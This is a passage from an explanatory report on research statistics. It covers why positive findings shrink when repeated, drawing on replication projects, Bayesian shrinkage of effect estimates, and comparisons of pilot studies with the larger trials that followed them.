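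Publication bias doesn't lower any of these chances, because the probability of publication cancels out of the formula. As in Dawid's argument, this holds only if each finding comes from a single attempt. Vu and Faridani conclude that replications fail so often because the original studies had low power.

### What a failed repeat of the same size adds

Vu and Faridani then asked how much a replication's result should change the probability that the true effect is practically zero. They call an effect "near null" if a study of the original size would have less than a 5% chance of reaching significance in the effect's direction. Such an effect lies within 0.315 standard errors of zero, which means it is smaller than 0.1 for the pilot in the running example.

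For a finding with a P value of 0.05, the probability of a near-null effect is:

| | Before the repeat | After a successful repeat | After a failed repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Social science | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.82 |

Psychology falls in between. A failure changes little because it was the likely outcome in any case. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of a near-null effect by

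(chance of failure if the effect is near null) / (chance of failure overall)

In economics, a failed repeat is about 1.3 times (0.97 / 0.75) as likely if the effect is near null as if it is real. In social science, where 90% of repeats would fail even if the effect were real, the ratio is less than 1.1. A successful repeat is informative because a near-null effect would produce one at most 5% of the time.

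These small updates are for repeats of the same size as the original. A larger study raises the chance of success for every effect that isn't tiny, so its failure is harder to explain by bad luck. The running example shows how much this matters. Someone who started from the Cochrane prior would give a 9% chance, after the pilot, to an effect smaller than 0.1 in either direction. If they then heard only that a repeat had not been significant in the pilot's direction, that chance would change as follows:

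| People per group in the repeat | Chance of failure overall | Chance of an effect smaller than 0.1 after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65% | 14% |
| 500 | 14% | 61% |

If they also learned that the larger study's estimate was 0.05, the chance would be 69%. For this reason, Vu and Faridani advise replicators to use the largest sample they can.

### Comparing the model with prediction markets

Before the three replication projects reported their results, academics traded contracts on which findings would replicate, and the final prices serve as forecasts. Vu and Faridani compared these prices with their own forecasts for 70 findings, after adjusting their model for the replications' actual sample sizes. They scored both by the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting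 50% would score 0.25.

The model scored 0.216 and the markets 0.220, which is close to a tie with 70 findings. The model did better in economics (0.188 against 0.226), the markets did better in social science (0.190 against 0.217), and both scored 0.243 in psychology. Both did only modestly better than a constant forecast of 50%, so neither is a precise guide to an individual finding.

The result is still striking because the traders could use everything they knew about the research question, the authors and earlier attempts, while the model used little more than the original test statistics. The markets were also too optimistic on average.

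### How strongly null trials speak against the hoped-for effect

A trial's planners have to state the effect they want to be able to detect, and that makes it possible to ask how well the result fits their hope. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron, in *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results*, did this for 169 nonsignificant main results that six leading medical journals published in 2021. They calculated the likelihood ratio, which is the Bayes factor for "no effect" against one exact alternative, here the effect in the sample size calculation. If z is the estimate and A the planned effect, both divided by the standard error, then

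likelihood ratio = exp(A²/2 − zA)

For the running example's larger study and a planned effect of 0.2, this gives the 12 to 1 calculated earlier.

Of the 169 results, 91% favoured no effect over the planned effect. The ratio was above 10 for 69% of them, above 100 for 52% and above 1,000 for 30%. The P value barely predicted the ratio (correlation 0.16). In *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine*, Hoekstra, Monden and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern in 43 null results from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using a standard alternative hypothesis instead of each trial's planned effect. The evidence for no effect was strong on average but varied a lot, and trial size predicted its strength better than the P value did.

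Two of Perneger and Gayet-Ageron's examples have nearly identical results but very different likelihood ratios. A hazard ratio compares the rate of bad outcomes in the two groups, and a figure below 1 favours the treatment. It was 0.89 (interval 0.76 to 1.03) in a trial of celecoxib in colon cancer and 0.88 (interval 0.74 to 1.05) in a trial of a monitoring method in heart failure. The likelihood ratio, which compares no effect with the effect the trial was planned to detect, was 1.05 for celecoxib, favouring neither hypothesis, and 9.6 for the monitoring method, favouring no effect. The likelihood ratios differ because the celecoxib trial was planned to detect a hazard ratio of 0.79 and the monitoring trial a more ambitious 0.70.

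Planning for a larger effect therefore makes a null result look more decisive. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron acknowledge that investigators may exaggerate the effect they expect in order to justify a trial they can afford. If a trial has 90% power for its planned effect and then estimates an effect of exactly zero, A is 3.24 and the likelihood ratio favors no effect over the planned effect by 191 to 1. Against an effect half as large, which might still be worth having, the ratio is less than 4 to 1.

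The conclusion that null trials usually give strong evidence against the planned effect is compatible with the Cochrane analysis, which found that null trials often miss real effects. For 90% power, the true effect must be 3.24 standard errors, but the median in the Cochrane trials is 0.84, about a quarter of that. Many treatments probably have effects that are above zero but well below what their planners hoped for. A null result should therefore sharply lower belief in the planned effect, but it should lower belief in a smaller effect much less unless the trial was very large.

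### A test of shrinkage on 167 online experiments

The best test of shrinking estimates towards a typical value is whether the shrunken estimates come closer to what a second study finds. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) ran this test at Meta in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, using 167 experiments that the company had run twice. Online companies run many randomised experiments on changes to their products and often choose the changes that look best, so their estimates for those changes suffer from the winner's curse.

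They compared three estimates. One took the first experiment at face value. Another combined it with a single normal prior for all the experiments, using the updating formula from the running example. The third also adjusted the width of the prior for each experiment, so that a wrong guess about the spread of effects would matter less.

| Estimate | Average error (× 1,000) | Share of 90% intervals that held |
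|---|---|---|
| Face value | 1.280 | 92% |
| One prior for all | 1.121 | 91% |
| Prior adjusted for each experiment | 1.012 | 91% |

Shrinkage cut the average error by 12% with the single prior and by 21% with the adjusted one. The errors were small even before shrinkage. The outcome is the ratio between the treated and untreated groups, and an error of 1.280 on this scale is about an eighth of one percent. Even a perfect estimate of the true effect would show some error, because the repeat it is compared with has chance error of its own.

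Shrinking estimates with the Cochrane-based prior made them more accurate in two studies. In *Evaluating a shrinkage estimator for the treatment effect in clinical trials*, the shrunken estimates were closer to the truth than the usual ones, both for significant trials and for trials in general. In the simulated trials of *Meta-analysis with a single study*, shrinkage reduced the typical error among significant results from 0.42 to 0.29 and raised the share of 95% intervals that contained the true effect from 90% to 95%.

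The Meta experiments are the more convincing evidence because the second results came from real data, but they are also the least like the running example. The same company ran both experiments on the same product, so the true effect probably changed little between them. It may differ much more between a pilot and a larger trial in different hospitals.

### What a collection cannot show about one treatment

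A prior estimated from a collection of trials applies to a particular treatment only if nothing known in advance sets that treatment apart from the others. Van Zwet and colleagues acknowledge that something always does, such as the disease, the patients or the sponsor. In their 2020 paper, they suggest using the average as a benchmark. Someone with good reasons for optimism can treat it as a lower limit on the chance of success, and someone with good reasons for doubt can treat it as an upper limit. The tables would give the same answer for a drug with a well-understood mechanism and a treatment with no plausible mechanism if both pilots had a z-value of 2.2.

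The analyses also don't account for the direction of effects. Reviewers code their comparisons in different ways, so a positive number can mean that patients got better or worse. The Cochrane prior therefore can't show whether new treatments tend to work better than old ones, and it assigns equal probability to benefit and harm.

The method also cannot separate true effects from systematic errors, because it removes only chance error. If assessors in many trials knew which patients had received the treatment and scored those patients more generously, the estimated "true" effects would include this bias, and the prior would be too wide. An exact repeat of such a trial would have the same bias and could well be significant again.

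None of these collections consists of pilots whose treatments all went on to a large trial regardless of the pilot's result, so a reader who has only the pilot has to judge which collection it most resembles.

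## What happened when positive findings were repeated with larger samples

Priors from large collections of trials depend on inferences about true effects, which nobody can observe. Replication projects provide a more direct check. Researchers choose a set of published findings, repeat each study with new participants or new data, and compare the two results. The original study corresponds roughly to the pilot in the running example, and the replication to the larger study.

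In most replication projects, a team picks one key result from a paper, asks the original researchers for their materials, and writes down its procedure and analysis before collecting any data. Other researchers, often including the original ones, review the plan. The project then reports every result, whether or not it is significant, so its estimates should not suffer from the winner's curse.

### The first large projects

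*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports the results of repeating 100 studies published in three leading psychology journals in 2008. Of the 97 studies that originally had a positive result, 35 (36%) gave a significant result in the same direction when repeated. The average correlation was 0.403 in the original studies and 0.197 in the repeats. For a comparison of two equal groups, these correspond to effect sizes of about 0.88 and 0.40 on the scale used in the running example.

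These replications were only slightly larger than the originals, with a median of about 68 observations compared with 54. They succeeded much more often when the original evidence was stronger. Of the replications whose original P value was below 0.001, 20 of 32 succeeded, compared with only 6 of 23 when it was between 0.02 and 0.04, the range that includes the invented pilot's 0.03.

In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments from 2010 to 2015 with samples about five times as large as the originals. Thirteen of the replications (62%) succeeded, but the average effect was again only about half the original. Vu and Faridani estimate that the larger samples in these two projects and an earlier one in economics raised success rates by 30% to 36%, compared with replications of the original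 size.

Laboratory research on cancer shows a similar decline. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) cites a 2021 project in which the median replication effect was 85% smaller than the original. Judged by five criteria, 40% of the positive results replicated, compared with 80% of the few null results.

### The SCORE project

The largest project so far was part of SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) retested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals covering business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology.

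Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) were statistically significant again, with the same pattern as the original. The rate is 49.3% if each paper counts equally, since some papers contributed several claims. The median correlation was 0.25 in the originals and 0.10 in the replications, equivalent to standardized mean differences of about 0.52 and 0.20 between two equal-sized groups. Tyner and colleagues also report an 82% fall in "shared variance", but this is the same decline, which looks larger because the correlation is squared.

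| Project | Findings repeated | Sample compared with the original | Significant again in the same direction | Effect compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 100 studies | about 1.3 times | 36% | about half |
| Camerer and colleagues | 21 studies | about 5 times | 62% | about half |
| Tyner and colleagues | 164 papers | about 2.6 times | 49% | about 40% |

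Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the education figure comes from only 13 papers, and the differences between disciplines were well within what chance could produce.

The size of the decline varied more with the kind of data. About 60% of the papers had replications that collected new data, and their median correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.11. Replications of the other papers tested the claim on existing data that the original researchers had not used, such as another survey, and the median fell only from 0.13 to 0.10. This second group started from much smaller effects, and a modest published effect usually has less room for exaggeration. The two groups also came from different disciplines, so this comparison is only suggestive.

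About 10% of papers had a significant result in the opposite direction. There were 16 such results among the 164 effects, but chance would produce only about four if none of the effects were real. Some of the replications must therefore have measured something different from the original, or differed from it in setting or analysis more than their teams thought.

### Thirteen ways to judge a replication

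Success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across the 13 criteria that Tyner and colleagues applied. The larger study in the running example, which estimated an effect of 0.05, fails all 12 statistical criteria. If it had found 0.15, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.27, it would have met some of these criteria and failed others, as the last column of this table shows.

| Criterion | The replication succeeds if | Rate in SCORE | Larger study finds 0.15 |
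|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | both studies pooled are significant | 75% | succeeds |
| Small telescopes | it is not significantly below the effect that the original had 33% power to detect | 69% | fails |
| Bayesian meta-analysis | both studies pooled give at least moderate evidence of an effect | 59% | succeeds |
| Prediction interval | its estimate is within the range expected from the original, given both studies' chance error | 51% | succeeds |
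| Subjective judgement | the project's researchers think it did | 51% | depends on the judge |
| Replication Bayes factor | it fits the original's claim better than no effect | 50% | fails |
| Statistical significance | it is significant in the same pattern | 49% | succeeds |
| Sceptical P value | it contradicts a sceptic whom the original could not convince | 49% | fails |
| Correspondence test | the two effects are equivalent or differ only trivially | 45% | undecided |
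| Sum of P values | the two P values together are small enough | 42% | succeeds |
| Original's interval | its estimate is inside the original's 95% interval | 39% | succeeds |
| Bayes factor | it favours an effect by more than 10 to 1 on its own | 35% | fails |
| Replication's interval | the original's estimate is inside its own 95% interval | 29% | fails |

Most of the spread in these rates arises because the criteria measure different things. Pooling gives high rates because every original result was positive, which pulls the pooled result in that direction. Tyner and colleagues recommend pooled measures only where it is safe to assume there was no selection. Some of the spread also arises because the criteria cover different sets of papers, since most require statistics that some papers don't provide. The correspondence test covers only 108 papers, while statistical significance covers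 all 164.

The interval criteria penalise any change in the size of the effect, including an increase. The last one is especially hard for large replications to meet, because a more precise study has a narrower interval, which is more likely to exclude an inflated original estimate. A tiny replication could pass because its interval is wide enough to include almost anything.

Simonsohn's small-telescopes criterion tests whether the original study could have detected an effect as small as the replication suggests. A pilot with 20 people per group has 33% power for an effect of 0.48, so a replication estimate of 0.15 easily fails the test. A study with 206 people, the median sample in SCORE, has the same power for an effect of about 0.21, so a replication can pass more easily.

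None of these criteria shows how far to revise a belief, because they only classify a replication as a success or failure. Pooling comes closest, since it weights the studies by precision, as the updating formula does with a flat prior, but it doesn't discount the original. It is better to start with the replication's estimate and interval, and to add the original only after discounting it. If the larger study had found 0.15, the sceptic's mean would be 0.16, with an 83% chance of an effect above 0.1 and a 23% chance of one above 0.2. Those figures would guide a decision about the treatment, and they don't depend on whether the replication is called a success.

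### What "99.6% power" hides

The median replication in SCORE had 99.6% power to detect an effect as large as the original estimate. If that estimate was too high, the replication had less power to detect the true effect, and its failure is less decisive than the 99.6% figure suggests. The same is true of a study planned around a pilot's estimate. The Open Science Collaboration calculated its 92% average power in the same way, as *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) points out.

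The loss can be large. For a replication with the stated power at the reported effect, the chance of success at smaller true effects is:

| True effect as a share of the reported one | Stated power of 92% | Stated power of 99.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 75% | 71% | 93% |
| 50% | 39% | 64% |
| 40% | 27% | 45% |
| 25% | 13% | 21% |

In the replications by Tyner and colleagues, median power to detect an effect 75% as large as the original was 94.5% for papers repeated with new data and 83.7% for those repeated with existing data. Camerer and colleagues planned for smaller effects. According to the University of Innsbruck, their replications were likely to detect an effect half as large as the original.

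Reports of replication projects usually compare the success rate with the average power. The Open Science Collaboration expected about 89 of 97 positive findings to replicate if every original effect was true and accurately estimated, but 35 did. *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* (2026) calls this comparison invalid because the projects select original findings that were significant, which inflates the expected success rate, and because the calculation leaves out differences between laboratories.

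Suppose instead that every original effect was real but smaller than reported, by the ratio the replications found. A typical replication would then succeed about 38% of the time in the psychology project and 49% of the time in SCORE. The actual rates were 36% and 49%. But the SCORE rate would also be about 49% if 48% of the findings were exactly right and the rest were pure chance, so we can't tell from the success rate alone whether a typical original was false or only exaggerated.

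### False, exaggerated or different?

The psychology project set off a dispute over what its failed replications meant. In *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) argued that many replications had changed the original study. For example, one original asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, but its replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon.

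They estimated the effect of such changes from the Many Labs project, in which 36 laboratories each tried to repeat the same 16 studies. When they treated each laboratory's result as the original, only 65.5% of the other laboratories' estimates fell inside its confidence interval. At that rate, more than 34 of the 100 psychology replications would be expected to fail even if every original finding was true. They added that when Many Labs pooled its data, it replicated 85% of the original studies, but only 34% of single replications fell inside the published study's confidence interval.

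In the project's reply, *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016) pointed out that when two laboratories' results missed each other in Many Labs, the second estimate was the larger one about half the time. In the psychology project, 83% of the replications found a smaller effect than the original, and only 5% had a confidence interval entirely above the original estimate. Random differences between laboratories would not push so many results in the same direction. Lakens (2016) thought the project should never have included the confidence-interval measure, because it has no reliable benchmark.

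Gilbert and colleagues also argued that changes in procedure tend to weaken a result rather than strengthen it. Before the replications began, the project asked the original researchers whether they endorsed the plans. Endorsed replications succeeded 59.7% of the time and the others 15.4%. In *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, Gilbert and colleagues described a study in which Stanford students watched a video about admissions at their own university. The replication team showed the same video, in English, to students in Amsterdam, and the replication failed. The team then ran a version in Massachusetts without the references to Stanford, and its result was much closer to the original.

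The Amsterdam case is persuasive, but the endorsement figures are weaker evidence than they look. Of the researchers who did not endorse a plan, 18 never answered and 11 raised concerns. Anderson and colleagues suggest that researchers who doubted their own findings may have been less willing to endorse a replication. They proposed revising the disputed plans until the original researchers or other experts were satisfied, then repeating the studies. A later project, Many Labs 5, did roughly this for ten of the studies. The revised plans produced effects about as small as the plans from the first replications did, so poor copying probably explains few of the failures.

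The strength of the original evidence predicted replication success much better than the skill of either team did, as we would expect if the original results were exaggerated. Etz and Vandekerckhove (2016), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project*, reanalysed 72 pairs of studies with Bayes factors. Taken at face value, 43% of the original studies gave strong evidence of an effect, but only 26% did after a correction for publication bias. In 64% of the pairs, neither study gave strong evidence for or against an effect, and no replication gave strong evidence that the effect was zero.

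Etz and Vandekerckhove conclude that small samples and publication bias are enough to explain the failed replications. They also find that many replications were too small, because the teams chose their sample sizes using inflated estimates from the original studies. Their finding on the evidence for no effect depends partly on the alternative hypothesis. When the alternative is the original result, as in the replication Bayes factor, about 20% of the replications strongly favoured no effect. But with that test, an exaggerated original estimate counts as evidence for no effect.

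Exaggeration probably isn't the full explanation either. The nonsignificant P values in the psychology project would have averaged about 0.33 if every true effect had been half the reported size, and about 0.53 if all the failed effects had been zero. The P values of the 64 nonsignificant replications averaged roughly 0.46, which suggests a mixture of inflated true findings and false ones. For their 21 experiments, Camerer and colleagues estimated that about 67% of the original findings were true and that the true effects were 71% as large as reported. They concluded that false findings and inflated true ones both contribute. Multiplying the two figures gives 48%, close to the observed halving.

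Some of the uncertainty exists before anyone collects new data, because a published result can depend on one team's reasonable choices about analysis. In another part of SCORE, at least five analysts worked independently on the data from each of 100 papers. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 74% of the analyses led to the original conclusion, 24% to no effect or an unclear result, and 2% to the opposite conclusion. A replication that uses the same analysis won't show whether the result depends on the original team's choices.

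How much to revise a belief depends on which of the three explanations is right. If the original finding was exaggerated, the estimate should be smaller, and if it was false, the estimate should be near zero. If conditions changed, the original estimate would still hold for its own setting, but the evidence for that explanation is strong only in particular cases, such as the Stanford video, where the reason was visible before the result came in.

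### How far published findings can stand in for pilots

The most important similarity between the original studies in these projects and promising pilots is that both drew attention because they were positive. SCORE and Camerer et al. repeated only positive results. The median original study in psychology had about 54 observations, not many more than the 40 in the running example.

The replicated studies also differ from pilots in other ways. The Open Science Collaboration usually repeated the last experiment in each article, reasoning that the first was more often a preliminary demonstration. This mostly left out the studies most like pilots, which might well have replicated less successfully. However, pilots that are reported regardless of their results should exaggerate effects less than journal articles do.

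A larger trial often has the same team, treatment and kind of patient as its pilot, while replications are usually run by other researchers, sometimes in another country and years later. Some of the decline in these projects may come from those differences. The SCORE papers also include surveys and studies of existing records as well as experiments, and hardly any of them resemble a trial of a medical treatment. Replication teams could take on only the work they could afford, and they completed work on 164 of the 1,500 eligible papers.

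These projects therefore give a rough starting point for a pilot about which little else is known. Shrinking the pilot's 0.70 by the ratios they found gives about 0.29 to 0.35, between the sceptic's 0.20 and the Cochrane prior's 0.46. A reader who knows more about the finding can improve on this average shrinkage. In SCORE, the best methods of collecting people's forecasts predicted 76% and 78% of replication outcomes correctly, so informed judgement about which findings are plausible is worth including in a prior.

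## Pilots compared with the larger trials that followed them

A pilot and the larger trial that grew out of it match the running example more closely than a published study and its replication do. Several research groups have collected such pairs and compared the results. Most of the ways a pair can enter these collections favour pilots that looked good, so interpreting the figures requires knowing how each collection was assembled.

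### Childhood obesity programmes

Beets, Weaver and colleagues (2020), in *Identification and evaluation of risk of generalizability biases*, searched for pilots of programmes meant to improve children's weight, diet, exercise, sleep or screen time, and for larger trials of the same or similar programmes. They found 741 pilots and 362 larger trials, but could match only 39 of the larger trials to a pilot. Half of the larger trials had 312 participants or fewer, much smaller than the running example's study of 1,000.

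They suspected larger trials often disappoint because the programme changes as it grows. They listed nine features that can make a pilot's results look better than a larger trial's, and three reviewers checked every pair for these features. The most common, in 19 pairs, was delivery by someone more expert than the people who would deliver the programme later. In one pair, a researcher trained in physical education taught the pilot's lessons, and ordinary classroom teachers taught them in the larger trial. Another programme ran for 4 weeks in the pilot and 17 weeks in the trial. A third pilot measured exercise with pedometers, while its trial used accelerometers, which are more reliable.

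Beets and colleagues put all the outcomes on the scale used in the running example. These are the changes in effect size from pilot to larger trial when the trial dropped a feature:

| Feature of the pilot | Pairs with the feature | Change in effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert delivery | 19 | −0.33 | −0.56 to −0.09 |
| Shorter programme | 15 | −0.34 | −0.50 to −0.19 |
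| More support for the people delivering it | 13 | −0.35 | −0.64 to −0.05 |
| Less reliable measurements | 4 | −0.36 | −0.63 to −0.09 |
| More receptive participants | 3 | −0.07 | −0.27 to 0.14 |

They describe the falls as larger than those in pairs without the feature, but don't make clear whether the figures are the whole fall or only the extra part. When the larger trial kept the expert delivery, the effect hardly changed (−0.02, interval −0.24 to 0.21). When it kept the extra support, the effect fell by 0.13 (interval from a fall of 0.30 to a rise of 0.04). Only eight pairs kept the expert delivery and only four kept the support, so the evidence that delivery matters is weaker than it looks.

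This collection includes a pilot only if its team published it, decided to go ahead, found the money for a larger trial and then published that too. Most of these steps favour pilots with high estimates, which tend to be too high because of the winner's curse. The last step may instead make the drop from pilot to larger trial look smaller. If some teams never published a disappointing larger trial, the average drop was bigger than the table shows.

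Beets and colleagues found many cases in which a team went straight to a larger trial when its pilot results should have led to a second pilot. They found no programme that had gone through a series of pilots.

The designs also differed, since only the larger trials had to have a comparison group. If a pilot only measures children before and after a programme, any improvement that would have happened anyway looks like an effect of the programme. Putting the results on a common scale doesn't remove that improvement, so some of the fall in effect size between pilot and trial may come from adding a comparison group.

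### When the larger trial changed nothing obvious

To find out how much changes in delivery contribute to the drop in effects, we need to know how far effects fall when delivery stays the same. Two later reviews by overlapping teams estimated this. *Impact of risk of generalizability biases in adult obesity interventions* (Beets, von Klinggraeff and colleagues, 2021) matched 114 pilots of adult obesity programmes with larger trials. *Are the Risk of Generalizability Biases Generalizable?* (von Klinggraeff, Pfledderer and colleagues, 2024) covered programmes on smoking, alcohol, interpersonal violence, and behaviour that spreads sexually transmitted infections. It identified 69 pairs, 47 of which had usable data for the main analysis.

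| Average fall in effect size | Adult obesity | Smoking, alcohol, violence and sexual health |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot had a feature that the larger trial dropped | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Pilot did not have the feature | 0.15 | 0.24 |

If chance and selection cause the falls in the bottom row and changed delivery causes the rest, then chance and selection account for about 37% of the total fall for adult obesity and 63% for the other fields. Changed delivery would account for the remaining 0.26 for adult obesity and 0.14 for the other fields.

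Running larger trials only after promising pilots could easily produce falls as large as those in the bottom row. Suppose the invented treatment's true effect is 0.2 and teams go ahead whenever a 40-person pilot estimates at least 0.2. The pilots that lead to a trial will have an average estimate of 0.45, so the estimate will fall by an average of 0.25 in the larger trials even though the true effect is the same.

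Von Klinggraeff and colleagues found that even when the larger trials dropped no feature of the pilots, their effects were only 33% to 49% of the pilots' effects. The same reduction would take the running example's 0.70 to between 0.23 and 0.34, close to the range that the replication projects imply.

### Why the split is only rough

Some problems with this comparison make changed delivery look less important than it is. Von Klinggraeff and colleagues estimated the falls separately for each feature, and only 11 of their 69 pairs had none of the features. The pairs without expert delivery therefore include some in which the larger trial shortened the sessions or moved to a different setting. Published reports also often don't say who delivered a programme, and the reviewers could not tell an unreported feature from an absent one.

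Some of the drop in effect that seems to come from no longer having experts deliver the program may come from the pilot's small size. Of the 19 childhood obesity pairs with expert delivery, 16 had a pilot of 100 people or fewer. Small pilots are easier for a research team to run personally, but they also overstate effects the most when teams select promising pilots for a larger trial.

The reviewers also took the features from published reports. Researchers have more reason to point out what changed since the pilot when the larger trial disappoints them, so reports of successful trials may leave it out. The features were not randomly assigned either, so pilots with expert delivery may have differed from the others in ways the reviewers did not record.

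The statistical evidence for a difference is not strong. Von Klinggraeff and colleagues describe the gap between 0.38 and 0.24 as small, with wide confidence intervals, and say selective reporting may explain part of it. The features also did not change the chance that the larger trial would find a significant effect.

Delivery by the research team is the best supported of the features. In the 2024 review, as in the childhood obesity pairs, effects did not fall when the same kind of expert delivered the programme in both the pilot and the larger trial. This is odd, because selection should have inflated those pilots' effects too. With so few pairs, chance may have hidden a fall.

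Researchers who have run both kinds of study also blame differences in how programmes are delivered. Von Klinggraeff, Dugger and colleagues (2022), in *Early-stage studies to larger-scale trials*, interviewed 24 people who had published a childhood obesity pilot and a larger trial of the same or a similar programme. Most agreed that pilots tend to overstate effects, citing close supervision by researchers, subjective measurements and unusually motivated volunteers. One called pilot participants "the cream of the crop". Another had used teachers in the pilot but staff without degrees in the main trial.

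Fifteen of the 24 interviewees said that pilot work was essential for winning funding, which gives researchers a reason to test a programme under the best possible conditions. This may explain why pilots have these features. A shortage of money does not seem to be the main cause, because the childhood obesity pilots with grants from major government funders had the features about as often as those with small university grants.

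#### What a changed programme means for belief

When specialists deliver a programme in a pilot and teachers deliver it in the larger trial, the larger trial measures the programme's effect with teachers. A school that could never afford specialists should rely on that result and largely ignore the pilot. If the running example's pilot used specialists and the larger study did not, the larger study's 0.05 would not apply directly to a clinic that could hire them.

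The clinic still has no good reason to go back to 0.70. Adding the full estimated effect of changed delivery, 0.14 to 0.26, to the larger study's 0.05 gives 0.19 to 0.31, which is generous because selection may explain part of the estimated effect. Even someone who thought the larger study had no bearing on specialist delivery would only return to their post-pilot mean of 0.20. That might justify a trial with specialists, but it is weak support for adopting the treatment.

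### Intensive care trials that reduced deaths

The obesity reviews included pilots whatever their results, but Kotani, Turi and colleagues (2023), in *Positive single-center randomized trials and subsequent multicenter randomized trials*, started only with successful trials. They searched three leading medical journals, up to the end of 2016, for randomised trials at a single hospital or centre that had found significantly fewer deaths among critically ill adults, then looked for later trials on the same question at several centres.

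The review found 19 single-centre trials, with a median of 231 patients. Other researchers had retested 16 of them in 24 multicentre trials, with a median of 1,192 patients. The later trials confirmed a significant fall in deaths for only one of the 16, found no significant difference for 14, and found significantly more deaths for one. The multicentre trials typically came eight years later.

These are seven of the 16, with the share of patients who died in each single-centre trial:

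| Treatment | Patients in the single-centre trial | Died with treatment and without | Patients in later trials | Later result for deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adrenaline for cardiac arrest | 1,183 | 68% and 79% | 8,014 | Fewer |
| Insulin to keep blood sugar low | 1,548 | 4.6% and 8.0% | 6,104 | More (28% against 25%) |
| Early kidney replacement therapy | 231 | 39% and 55% | 620, 488 and 3,019 | No significant difference |
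| Early goal-directed therapy for sepsis | 263 | 44% and 57% | 1,600, 1,341 and 1,260 | No significant difference |
| Fewer transfusions for gut bleeding | 921 | 5.0% and 8.9% | 936 | No significant difference |
| A beta blocker for septic shock | 154 | 49% and 81% | 151 | No significant difference |
| Terlipressin for gut bleeding | 76 | 20% and 42% | 161 and 219 | No significant difference |

The null results in the table vary a lot in how much they should change beliefs. The largest trial of early kidney replacement could estimate the difference in death rates to within about 4 percentage points either way, and the original trial had reported a difference of 16 points. The larger trial's null result is therefore strong evidence against the original claim.

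The later beta blocker trial was no larger than the first. If about a quarter of the patients died, a trial of 151 people could estimate the difference in mortality to within about 14 percentage points. It could rule out the original's 32-point reduction but not a 10-point reduction, which would be a large benefit in intensive care. The transfusion trial of 936 patients was hardly larger than its predecessor, and its title calls it a feasibility trial.

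Some of the later trials also made a different comparison from the original. The original terlipressin trial compared terlipressin plus another drug with a placebo. The two later trials compared terlipressin with a different drug and with a procedure to stop the bleeding. A comparison of two treatments that both work can be null without showing that either is useless. Some of the 14 null results seem to have refuted the original finding, and others to have left it in doubt.

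One success in 16 is still a poor record. For a typical trial in the Cochrane collection with a P value between 0.01 and 0.05, an identical repeat had about a 37% chance of also being significant. At that rate, 16 repeats would produce one success or none less than 1% of the time. Most of these later trials were also larger than the originals, which should have made any real survival benefit easier to detect.

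The way Kotani and colleagues chose the trials explains much of this. A trial of about 230 patients can find a significant difference in deaths only if the difference is very large, and few intensive care treatments have such large effects. Leading journals are also likely to prefer dramatic results. Death or survival was the main outcome in only 10 of the 19 trials, so in the other nine the striking result was one of several the researchers could have emphasised. Readers would not have seen a problem in standard checks of trial quality, in which 18 of the 19 trials had a low risk of bias.

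Kotani and colleagues lean towards a different explanation, that the people who run single-centre trials are often advocates of the treatment with skills that other hospitals lack, so their results may not transfer to those hospitals. This is plausible for sepsis, where patients in the later trials were less severely ill by one important measure. It is less convincing as a general explanation, because a result that reached significance by luck would also fail to transfer.

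A review of 82 intensive care trials gives better evidence of a real difference between single-centre and multicentre trials, because it did not require the single-centre trials to be positive. The odds ratios for death in single-centre trials were on average 0.64 times those in multicentre trials (interval 0.47 to 0.87), so treatments looked considerably better in the single-centre trials. Selection for significance in the review can't explain this gap, but unpublished negative trials could, as could more skilled delivery of treatment at single centres.

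### The FDA's 22 divergent cases

Before a large phase 3 trial, drug companies usually check a drug's safety in a few dozen people (phase 1) and look for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred (phase 2). Phase 2 trials are usually larger than pilots, but companies similarly use them to decide whether to pay for a bigger trial. The US Food and Drug Administration's *22 Case Studies* (2017) describes 22 cases since 1999 in which promising phase 2 results were not confirmed in phase 3. The unconfirmed result was effectiveness in 14 cases, safety in one, and both in seven.

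The agency did not set out to explain each failure, but the designs of the trials suggest several reasons.

Many phase 2 trials measured something other than what patients care about. Torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" cholesterol, as intended, but in a phase 3 trial of more than 15,000 people, those who took it were 25% more likely to have a major cardiac event and 58% more likely to die. A herpes vaccine produced antibodies at the same level as a natural infection, but 4.2% of vaccinated people caught the virus, against 4.6% of those given a placebo. In these cases the phase 2 result may have been accurate, and the mistake was to assume that a change in a blood test would lead to better health. A null result in phase 3 should weaken belief in that link.

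Some early trials had no comparison group. In a pilot of a pepper-based skin patch for nerve pain in people with HIV, all 12 patients knew they were getting the treatment, and most reported much less pain. Of the two controlled trials that followed, with 800 patients in total, one was positive and one was null. In a pilot of a device for emphysema, 35 patients had better breathing measurements than before treatment. When researchers compared the device with a sham operation in more than 300 patients, they found no difference after six months.

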